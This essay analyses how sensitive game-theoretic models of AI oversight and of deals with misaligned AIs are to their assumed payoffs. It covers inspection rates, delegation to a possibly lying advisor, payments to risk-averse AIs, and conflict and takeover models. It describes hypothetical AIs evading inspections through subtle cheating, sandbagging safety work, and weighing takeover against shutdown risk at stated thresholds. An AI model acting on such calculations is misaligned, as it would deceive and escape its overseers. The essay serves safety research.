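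Several developers facing the same AI would have an additional problem. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) studies several defenders who protect targets against one attacker. Under earlier solutions, a slight change in the attacker's payoffs could greatly change the defenders' payoffs and upset the equilibrium between them. The paper proves that a robust approximate equilibrium always exists when the defenders don't cooperate. This equilibrium can also give the defenders substantially more than the non-robust solutions.

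### Planning for a range of payoffs

A single δ treats every payoff as equally uncertain, but the developer sometimes knows some payoffs more precisely than others. If only the gain from undetected cheating is uncertain, by up to 1/3, an inspection rate of 0.25 is enough. Allowing for an error of 1/3 in every payoff would require a rate of 0.333.

Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, let each of the follower's payoffs lie anywhere within its own interval. The leader maximizes its worst-case payoff, assuming that the follower knows its true payoffs and best-responds to them. The games can have several stages. They also consider followers that look only a few steps ahead, where the leader is uncertain how the follower values the position at which it stops looking.

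Suppose the AI's gain is between 0.5 and 2 and its loss from getting caught is between 3 and 5. The worst combination for the developer is a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, so the developer inspects at a rate of 2/5 = 0.4. The other values in these ranges don't affect this rate, however likely they are.

At lower inspection rates, complying is best under some of these payoffs and cheating under others. Kroer and colleagues let the response vary with the payoffs and judge each of the leader's strategies by the response that is worst for the leader. They don't require a single response to be best across the whole range, because a strategy that achieves this often doesn't exist. In effect, the leader faces a hostile follower that can choose only actions that are best under some payoffs in the range.

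This is less cautious than treating the AI as completely hostile, unless the range includes an AI that would cheat even when certain to get caught.

Bayesian planning uses probabilities instead. The developer assigns a probability to each type of AI it might face and maximizes its average payoff. Suppose the AI's gain is 1 with probability 0.999 and 10 with probability 0.001. Deterring the rare type requires an inspection rate of 10/14, or about 0.714. The two options give the developer the following average payoffs:

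- At 0.2, it gets −0.2 from the common type and −82.2 from the rare one, an average of −0.28.
- At 0.714, it deters both types and gets −0.71.

Bayesian planning therefore keeps the rate near 0.2, while worst-case planning requires 0.714. If h is the probability of the rare type, the two rates are equally good when

0.2 + 82h = 0.714, or h ≈ 0.0063.

If the probability is above about 0.63%, the higher inspection rate is also better on average. A developer may struggle to tell 0.1% from 1%, especially for a type of AI it has never met. If it plans for 0.1% and inspects at 0.2 when the true figure is 2%, it gets 1.1 less per task than it would by inspecting at 0.714. If it inspects at 0.714 when 0.1% is correct, it loses only 0.43 per task.

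The developer can also use Bayesian planning to choose the size of the margin. Suppose the developer estimates the gain at 1, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2. The best inspection rate is about 0.305, which allows for almost four standard deviations and gives the developer an average payoff of −0.31. The common rule of thumb of allowing for two standard deviations, or a gain of 1.4, would set the rate at 0.259 and lower the average payoff to about −2.0, because the AI would still cheat about 2% of the time. The best rate depends on the extreme end of the error distribution, where the developer has the least evidence.

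Distributionally robust planning falls between these two approaches and plans for the worst case within a set of probability distributions. If the developer knows only that the rare type has a probability of at most 0.5%, it should keep its inspection rate near 0.2, but if the limit is 1%, it should raise the rate to 0.714. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) cites work on this approach, along with studies of security games that use payoff intervals or regret.

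### Minimax regret

Regret here means the difference between what the developer gets and what it could have got if it had known the AI's type. A minimax-regret strategy minimizes the largest possible regret. Like worst-case planning, it requires a range of types but no probabilities. It also counts missed opportunities as losses, which worst-case planning does not.

If the gain could be either 1 or 10, an inspection rate of 0.714 causes a regret of 0.51 when the gain is 1 and none when it is 10. A rate of 0.2 causes a regret of about 81.5 when the gain is 10. The minimax-regret inspection rate is therefore also 0.714.

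The two methods give different answers for the earlier project, where the developer gets 10 from honest work, −5 from sabotage and 0 from cancelling. Suppose the AI might prefer either honest work or sabotage. Under worst-case planning the developer cancels, which causes a regret of 10 if the AI would have been honest. Going ahead causes a regret of only 5 if the AI sabotages the project. If the developer has many such projects and hands two thirds of them to the AI, the average regret is 3.33 per project whichever the AI prefers, which is the lowest maximum regret the developer can achieve.

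| Planning method | Inspection rate if the gain is 1 or 10 | Share of projects handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.714 | None |
| Minimax regret | 0.714 | Two thirds |
| Bayesian | About 0.2 if a gain of 10 is less than 0.63% likely, otherwise 0.714 | All if sabotage is less than two thirds likely, otherwise none |

The minimax-regret strategy depends on which types the developer includes, even very unlikely ones. A developer following it would still hand over two thirds of the projects if they thought sabotage was 99% likely.

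### Trusting a prediction or staying safe

A developer may predict the AI's behaviour, for instance from its past choices, instead of estimating its payoffs. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a player can gain from using such a prediction and how much it risks. The "types" in the title are the opponent's possible strategies.

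In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player gets 1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't. Playing heads half the time guarantees the first player an average of 0. If the first player predicts that the opponent will always play heads, the best response is to play heads every time, for a payoff of 1.

The first player can compromise by trusting the prediction with probability λ and playing the safe strategy otherwise. With λ = 0.5, it plays heads 75% of the time. The first player then gets 0.5 if the opponent plays heads as predicted, which is 0.5 less than the best response would have earned. It gets −0.5 if the opponent plays tails, which is 1.5 less than the best response would have earned.

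In general, this player falls short of its best possible payoff by 1 − λ when the prediction is correct and by as much as 1 + λ when it is wrong. These two shortfalls add up to 2, and Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can do better on both. To fall short by at most 1 − λ when it correctly predicts tails, the player must play heads with probability at most (1 − λ)/2. If the opponent actually plays heads, the player then gets at most −λ when it could have had 1.

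The result extends to other games, including those where the players' interests are only partly opposed, because the calculation uses only the first player's payoffs. The bounds are exact when the safe strategy guarantees 0 and the opponent might use any strategy. In games with many rounds and changing circumstances, the results achieved may differ from the best possible by constant factors.

The trade-off is much less favourable in the inspection game. Suppose the developer predicts that the AI will comply even without inspections. For each percentage point the developer cuts from its inspection rate, it gains 0.01 if the prediction is correct and loses 0.89 if the AI always cheats. With λ = 0.5, the developer inspects half the time. It then gets 0.5 less than it would by never inspecting if the AI complies, and 44.5 less than it would by always inspecting if the AI always cheats.

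This comparison assumes that the AI's behaviour doesn't depend on the inspection rate. An AI with the original payoffs would respond to a rate of 0.5 by complying, so the developer would lose nothing by predicting wrongly. The trade-off is worst when the developer can't deter the AI.

A restricted Nash response is another way to combine trust and caution. The planner assumes that the opponent follows the predicted strategy with some fixed probability and otherwise plays a best response to the planner's strategy, then finds an equilibrium of this modified game. In Matching Pennies, the first player chooses heads and tails with equal probability if the assumed probability is below one half, but switches abruptly to trusting the prediction completely once it is above one half.

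Li and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Milec and others that uses restricted Nash responses in larger games and limits how much a perfect opponent can gain above the value of the game. Like the bound on regret, this limits the planner's own loss only in a zero-sum game, so it wouldn't protect a developer whose interests are only partly opposed to the AI's.

### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

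Another way to tolerate errors is to limit what the AI can influence. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who uses an AI's advice to decide which patients to treat. The designer doesn't know whether the AI is aligned, sharing the designer's goals, or misaligned, with exactly the opposite goals. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0.

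The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment. It chooses which additional patient attributes to reveal, and the AI reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report has to agree with the past data, or the designer would notice.

Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals only an attribute that separates 10% of patients from the rest. At best, those 10% all need treatment and the AI says so, which gives the designer 0.1. At worst, none of them need it and the AI claims that they do, which gives −0.1. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because the designer would do so only if at least half of them seemed to need treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, and the designer knows that only 30% need it.

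The designer chooses the size q of the group it separates, up to 0.3, and gains q at best or loses q at worst. If it counts only these extremes and thinks the AI is misaligned with probability α, its expected gain is q(1 − 2α). It should therefore reveal as much as is useful when α is below one half and nothing when α is above. If α is 0.1, full trust gains 0.24 on average. Limiting the group to 10% of patients guarantees a loss of no more than 0.1 but reduces the average gain to 0.08.

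Lying becomes easier when the share who need treatment is between one third and two thirds. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and an attribute separates exactly these patients from the other 60%. A misaligned AI can report that none of the 40% need treatment and that two thirds of the 60% do. This matches the overall figure of 40%, but the designer treats the 60% who don't need it and gets a payoff of −0.6.

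The designer can now hedge by separating slightly less than 20% of patients, so that the AI can no longer make it treat the larger group.

| What the designer does | Worst case | Best case | Best choice if the probability of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI fully | −0.6 | 0.4 | Below 1/3 |
| Hedges | About −0.2 | About 0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

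Hedging is more useful for some groups of patients than for others. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with two subgroups, in which 65% and 52% of patients need treatment. Their formulas imply that the designer should start hedging in the first subgroup when the probability of misalignment passes 12.5%, but in the second only when it passes about 48%. Hedging in the second subgroup would let the AI influence only 4% of the patients, so it would give up nearly all the possible benefit.

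This protection doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the AI's payoffs, because the worst case assumes that the AI wants to do as much harm as possible. Because of this assumption, the model leaves out AIs with partly opposed interests, which a designer might deter or bargain with. The model's best case is optimistic, because it assumes that the revealed attributes are as informative as possible. If they predict little, an aligned AI can help less than the table indicates, and the case for revealing them is weaker.

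### Actions missing from the table

All the methods above start from a fixed list of actions and vary the payoffs or the responses within it, so no margin protects against an action or outcome that the developer left out of the game.

Suppose the AI can also cheat in a subtler way that an inspection detects only 40% of the time. At an inspection rate of 0.25, the chance of getting caught is 0.1, so subtle cheating is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to an AI with exactly the payoffs the developer estimated. The AI therefore cheats this way, and the developer gets about −91 instead of −0.25. The margin was large enough to deter ordinary cheating, but subtle cheating had become the AI's best alternative.

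Omitting an outcome causes a similar problem. If successful cheating sometimes also gives the AI lasting access to a system it values at 50, its average gain may be far outside an interval based only on whether it passes or fails an inspection. A wide enough margin could happen to cover this gain, but the developer would have no reason to expect that from the calculation.

Maximin has the same weakness, although it makes no assumptions about the AI's payoffs. If a hostile AI cheats in the subtle way while the developer inspects everything, the developer gets −65 instead of the guaranteed −11. Restricting an AI's influence helps only if the restriction covers everything it can do. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, an AI that can affect 10% of patients can do at most 0.1 of harm, but only if its report is its only way to influence treatment.

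## How sensitive are proposed deals with misaligned AIs to their assumed payoffs?

Some proposals for dealing with a misaligned AI, one with goals its developer didn't intend, rely on payment instead of inspection. Paying the AI to cooperate gives it a reason not to rebel. But the developer has to estimate what the AI would accept, which depends on how much the AI values resources, how likely it thinks a rebellion is to succeed, and whether it trusts the developer to pay.

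### Paying a risk-averse AI

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Each extra dollar is then worth less to the AI than the one before, so it would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant as a fallback in case training also gives the AI the wrong goals, since it should still prefer a likely, modest payment to a less likely takeover.

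The suggested utility of having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a higher α means more risk aversion. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1, however rich the AI becomes. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63 to the AI, $394 is worth 0.98, and control of the universe is worth 1.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability P_win and leave it with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth P_win. If the AI cooperates, it expects to receive x dollars with probability P_pay and nothing otherwise, which is worth P_pay × (1 − e^(−αx)). Cooperating is better if

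x > −ln(1 − P_win/P_pay)/α.

In Forethought's main example, α is 0.01, P_win is 0.50 and P_pay is 0.51. The minimum payment is $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. That amount is the present value of all future payments, equal to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year.

### Which errors can a larger payment cover?

The table below changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Minimum payment |
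|---|---|
| None | $393 |
| α is 0.005 instead of 0.01 | $786 |
| P_win is 0.505 instead of 0.50 | $463 |
| P_win is 0.509 | $623 |
| P_win is 0.51 | No payment is enough |
| P_pay is 0.99 instead of 0.51 | $70 |
| P_pay is 0.50 | No payment is enough |

Only the product of the AI's risk aversion, α, and the payment, x, matters, so if α is half as large, the payment has to be twice as large. Forethought also considers an AI with α = 0.000001, which would need about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. That could still be worth paying for the work of a very capable system.

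No payment can make cooperation worth more than P_pay, because the AI's utility from money never exceeds 1. Doubling the offer from $394 to $788 raises the highest P_win at which the AI cooperates from 0.50 to only about 0.5098, and offering a hundred times as much still doesn't raise it to 0.51. An error of one percentage point in P_win or P_pay can therefore make the deal impossible, while a hundredfold error in α only makes it more expensive.

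Overpaying also doesn't help if the AI is much more risk-averse than the developer thinks. Forethought gives the example of an AI that could take a 99% chance of stealing $10 instead of cooperating. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but if α is above about 0.072, it tries to steal the $10 no matter how much the developer offers. It cares so little about amounts above $10 that it prefers a 99% chance of a small gain to a 51% chance of a large one.

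Increasing the AI's trust is more effective than increasing the payment. If P_pay is 0.99, an offer of $460 is enough even when P_win is 0.98. Forethought suggests that developers pay AIs during training and use, build a public record of keeping promises, and perhaps set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests. But developers control nearly everything an AI reads, and fake offers from developers or users give it grounds to doubt real ones.

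### What the AI keeps if it fails

The formula assumes that an AI ends up with the same amount if its rebellion fails as it would if it cooperated but was never paid. In the main example, a small departure from this assumption can prevent a deal. If a failed rebellion left the AI with just over $2, for instance because it had hidden some money during the attempt, rebelling would be worth more than 0.51, and no payment would be enough to make it cooperate.

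The same assumption can be changed in the developer's favour by supposing that the AI has savings it would lose in a failed rebellion but keep if it cooperated. With P_win at 0.50, savings of just over $69 are enough to deter the AI without any further payment. With P_win at 0.99, it would need savings of about $461 to be deterred. The savings work like a payment with P_pay equal to 1, so paying early can work when promising a larger payment wouldn't. This requires the AI to trust that the developer won't take its savings while it cooperates.

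### The shape of the AI's preferences

The small payments also depend on the AI's utility having an upper limit. If the AI valued the universe at 1.02 instead of 1, but still valued a few hundred dollars at about 1, it would refuse any modest payment under the original probabilities. With P_pay at 0.99, it would cooperate for some modest payment if it valued the universe at less than 1.98.

Risk aversion isn't enough if the AI's utility has no upper limit. Economists often model people as having logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth adds about the same amount of utility. Suppose the AI's utility is ln(1 + w) and a successful rebellion is worth $10^20. With the original probabilities, the developer would have to offer about 40% of that amount. With P_pay at 0.99, the developer would still have to offer about $13 billion. Forethought recommends a bounded utility function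 partly for this reason.

Giving an AI a real opportunity to take over isn't a safe way to test whether its utility is bounded. Forethought suggests training the AI on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and then testing it on prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments it reports, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with enormous stakes. A 2% imperfection matters when P_win and P_pay are almost equal, so these results support the proposal mainly where the AI thinks the developer is much more likely to pay than a rebellion is to succeed.

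### The case for a wide margin, and objections to the plan

Forethought recommends offering tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum. A larger offer leaves room for errors in estimating the AI's risk aversion, trust and confidence, and for an AI that doesn't follow the formula exactly. It may also be fairer if AIs have interests that matter morally. If the AI turns out to be aligned, the developer loses little, because the AI would probably spend the money on things the developer values.

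The calculations above support the argument about risk aversion, as long as the AI isn't too risk-averse. They support the argument about trust and confidence only if P_win is below P_pay. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be too sure of winning for any deal to work. It hopes that earlier, less powerful AIs will reveal their misalignment in return for payment and help to align their successors.

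Critics worry that an AI might accept payments only until it becomes powerful enough to rebel. In the main example, a rise of one percentage point in P_win would be enough to make it do so. Some argue that a risk-neutral AI could be safer in one respect, because it might attempt a takeover early and fail, which would give a clearer warning than a paid confession. Others reply that such an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, so the warning would come with serious danger. Critics also doubt that training would produce the right kind of caution, since a misaligned AI that learned to avoid all risks might avoid deals too.

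An AI that keeps savings with its developer could lose them through human error or a change of management. The chance of this grows over time, so escaping might seem safer than staying. Defenders of the deal reply that this AI cares very little about anything beyond its next $400 or so, which it will probably earn before any such loss. This reply assumes that the risk of loss is low over the time the AI needs to earn that amount.

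Outsiders could also try to hire the AI. Forethought argues that they would usually seem less trustworthy than the developer and couldn't make up for this with larger offers. If the AI thinks an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, it would turn down even an offer of the universe for $394 from a developer it thinks is 51% likely to pay. The margin is again small, since the AI would take the outsider's offer if it thought the outsider was 50.1% likely to pay, though the developer could respond by offering $800. Threats are harder to counter, because an outsider could threaten to destroy everything the AI values. The AI's response would depend on how closely it thinks each side can monitor its behaviour and whether it expects each side to act on what it sees.

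Some work, such as research on aligning later AIs, is hard to judge. If the AI is paid only when the developer likes its plan, it has a reason to write a plan that sounds convincing. Defenders propose a regular wage for following instructions, with a bonus once the developer can evaluate the work. Under the assumptions of the main example, Forethought calculates that $394 today corresponds to about $633 in five years. A larger bonus makes up for the delay, but not for any trust the AI loses by having to wait.

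### Bargaining with a risk-neutral AI

A risk-neutral AI values resources in proportion to their quantity. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the developer has to offer it more than half, even if the AI is certain to receive that share. If the probability that the AI receives what it was promised (P_pay) is only 0.51, the necessary share rises to about 98%. Such an offer would be hard to believe, and keeping the promise could give the AI enough power to take the rest.

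Risk-neutral and risk-averse AIs also differ widely in what they would want for smaller deals. Forethought considers an AI that might deliberately do poor work on a safety task because doing it well would lower its chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. To do the task well, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe, while a risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. If doing the task well really lowered the chance by two points, the risk-neutral AI would want almost 4% and the risk-averse AI about $4. Both deals would still be possible, because the payments only have to make up for a small change in the AI's prospects.

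Advocates of trading with misaligned AIs give an example of how estimates change a bargain. A slightly superhuman AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over and a 10% chance of destroying the world by accident. It offers not to attempt a takeover in return for 25% of all resources. The developer then reveals defences that reduce the AI's chance of success to 5%, so the AI has to accept less.

The example doesn't specify a bargaining rule, but its first split fits an equal division of what both sides gain by avoiding a conflict. Suppose each side values resources in proportion to its share. Without a deal, the AI expects 20% and humans expect 70%. A deal saves the 10% that an accident would destroy on average, and splitting this equally gives the AI 25% and humans 75%. If the AI's chance is 5% and the risk of an accident is still 10%, the same rule gives the AI 10% and humans 90%. Humans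 should then refuse the original proposal of 75%, because they expect 85% without a deal.

If the developer can't convince the AI that its chance is only 5%, there may be no deal, because the AI wants at least 20% and humans will give at most 15%. More generally, a deal fails if the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds the developer's by more than the 10 points a deal would save. Revealing the defences could resolve the disagreement, but it might also help the AI get around them. Advocates therefore suggest that trusted representatives of both sides exchange information in a sealed system and reveal only the agreement they reach.

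With α = 0.01 and P_pay at 0.51, a risk-averse AI would need about $50 if P_win were 20% and $10 if it were 5%. The developer could pay $50 in either case, without having to settle which value of P_win is right.

### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use illustrative payoffs to model what might happen without such deals. Humanity and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. If one side attacks and the other doesn't resist, the side that was attacked permanently loses its power.

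| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | Humanity 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humanity 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humanity ignores | Humanity 0, AI 5,000 | Humanity 3,000, AI 3,000 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the only equilibrium is mutual attack. With the other payoffs fixed, peace becomes an equilibrium only if its payoff rises from 3,000 to at least 5,000 for both sides. If every payoff could be wrong, the errors would have to reach 1,000, a fifth of the payoff range, before peace could become an equilibrium.

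A smaller error can change the kind of conflict predicted. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting back and 0 by not resisting. If both figures were off by just over 500 for humanity, so that not resisting paid more than fighting back, humanity would do better to surrender. The predicted outcome would then be an unopposed AI attack instead of mutual destruction.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more from peace. A later extension of their model covers the case where the two sides already have economic ties when the AI becomes powerful. With moderate ties, peace gives each side 3,500. Humanity gets 3,000 if it attacks a peaceful AI, the AI gets 4,000 if it attacks a peaceful humanity, and each gets 500 if both attack. The AI still does best by attacking, so mutual attack remains the only equilibrium.

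This result is much less robust. If the AI's payoff from attacking a peaceful humanity were 3,400 instead of 4,000, peace would also be an equilibrium. Reducing that payoff by 500 is enough to make the AI indifferent between attacking and remaining peaceful, compared with the 2,000 needed for each side in the original game. Developers who relied on the model to decide whether moderate trade can prevent conflict would need to estimate accurately how much more the AI gains by attacking than by remaining peaceful.

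With deep ties, peace gives each side 4,000. Humanity would get 2,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, and the AI would get 3,000 by attacking a peaceful humanity. Mutual attack still gives each 500. The game is now a stag hunt, with both peace and mutual attack as equilibria. Humanity does better to remain peaceful if it thinks the AI's probability of attacking is below 80%, and the AI does better to remain peaceful if it thinks humanity's probability of attacking is below two thirds. Peace is risk-dominant, so modest doubts about the other side wouldn't justify an attack.

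### Trade or steal

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for humans might leave them something. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips wants zinc that humans own. He assumes only how each side ranks the outcomes, not particular payoffs, then weakens the humans' position step by step.

The AI first chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and humans can punish theft. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so it trades if it expects humans to punish theft. Humans do so only if punishing harms them less than letting the theft pass. For example, if unpunished theft harms them by 10, the AI trades when punishing harms them by 9 but steals when punishing harms them by 11. The result reverses when the harm from punishing rises from just below 10 to just above it, even if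 the AI's payoffs stay the same. The AI can also get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing.

Thompson then assumes that the AI is too powerful to punish but that humans can move to the territory of a rival AI. The AI can steal everything once, for a payoff of S, and get only s in each later period because many humans have left. Or it can take a smaller amount each period, for a payoff of T, and they stay. Here S is greater than T, and T is greater than s. If the AI values the next period at δ times the current one, it limits what it takes when

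δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The same condition applies if humans can't leave but have less reason to produce after losing everything. In that case, the AI gains more by taxing them than by taking everything they have.

Thompson's ranking ensures that a sufficiently patient AI will limit its theft, but it doesn't determine how patient the AI must be. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the threshold for the discount factor δ is 0.5. If humans remain more productive after a theft, so that s is 5, the threshold rises to 0.8, and an AI with δ = 0.7 would steal everything instead of taxing.

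If s were above T, no amount of patience would protect humans. This could happen if the AI used the stolen resources to run machines that produced more than it could collect in taxes. Thompson replies that even an AI better than humans at mining zinc might leave the mining to them, because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. That argument supports taxation only if the AI gains more by leaving humans the resources they need than by replacing them.

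In the most pessimistic case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, and humans respond by producing just enough to survive. The AI can ignore them for a payoff of I, or pay in advance for zinc that would be worth E to it if delivered immediately. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI values it at βE, so it pays if β is at least I/E. With E = 5 and I = 4, β has to be at least 0.8. Better opportunities elsewhere would raise I, so a more capable AI might have less reason to trade.

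Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither credibly punish the AI nor escape, and the AI is impatient. The model supports this conclusion only if its payoff rankings hold, including the assumption that theft reduces what the AI can get later.

### Confrontation under the threat of shutdown

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In his model, an AI receives a reward of 1 in each period, but humans shut it down with probability p per period. It values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now. The AI can instead take over at once, which reduces its payoff by C. It also loses the current period's reward, but it then receives 1 in every later period with no risk of shutdown.

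Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI gains by taking over if C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

When γ is 0.99 and p is 0.01, the threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. An AI that faces a cost of 48 takes over, while one that faces a cost of 49 cooperates. The threshold itself is sensitive to the other inputs:

| γ | p | Highest cost at which takeover is worthwhile |
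|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 48.75 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 15.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 32.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.7 |

Humans also choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first. Saklakov argues that peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would be worse off taking over. If it would be better off, humans who understand this won't trust it. He also predicts conflict if the AI is exactly indifferent, but whether conflict follows in that case depends on how the AI breaks the tie.

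The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability P_win and that failure leads to permanent shutdown. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and a cost of 1, the AI takes over only if P_win is above about 52%, so an AI with an even chance of success would cooperate. This is despite the AI gaining about 47.8 by taking over in Saklakov's original version of this case, a margin that makes the result look robust to small errors.

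The model can also be used to compare offers to the AI. In the same case, where success is certain, humans would have to almost double the AI's reward per period to make cooperation better for it. Alternatively, they could reduce its risk of shutdown from 1 in 100 per period to about 1 in 4,850. The second offer has a drawback, because humans might need to shut down an AI that turned out to be dangerous. Saklakov would prefer to align the AI so that it would lose a great deal, by its own values, from harming humans or seizing power.

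### Which conclusions survive other numbers?

The effect of an AI's patience depends on the model. A more patient AI is less likely to steal everything in Thompson's repeated games, because theft reduces its later income, but more likely to take over in Saklakov's model, because takeover protects its later income. In that model, with a shutdown risk of 10% and a cost of 3, raising the discount factor γ from 0.85 to 0.90 changes the outcome from cooperation to confrontation.

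An estimate of the AI's patience is therefore little use without an estimate of what it would earn after taking over. Saklakov assumes that the AI's reward per period stays the same after a takeover, while Thompson assumes that it falls below what the AI could get by taxing humans. In Saklakov's case with γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and a cost of 1, the AI would cooperate if takeover reduced its later reward by slightly more than 48%.

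A sufficiently patient AI can also find takeover worth attempting when it is unlikely to succeed. With p = 0.01 and a cost of 1, an AI with a 5% chance of successful takeover would still attempt it if γ were about 0.9995, since the expected gain lasts so long. This result requires the total value of future rewards to keep growing as the AI becomes more patient, so it wouldn't apply to an AI with the bounded utility that Forethought recommends.

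| Model | Holds over a wide range of inputs | Depends on particular numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's payments | Small payments are enough if utility is bounded and the AI is much surer of payment than of winning | The $394 payment, and whether any deal is possible when the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51 |
| Bargaining over shares | Both sides can gain if they agree on the odds and conflict would destroy something | The 75–25 split |
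| Salib and Goldstein's conflict | Peace is not an equilibrium if each payoff is wrong by less than 1,000 | Whether moderate economic ties can prevent an attack |
| Thompson's repeated theft | A sufficiently patient AI limits its theft if taxing pays more per period than what remains after ruining humans | The patience required |
| Saklakov's confrontation | A sufficiently patient AI gains by removing a constant risk of shutdown if takeover can succeed and its later reward doesn't fall to nothing | The cost threshold of 48.75 |
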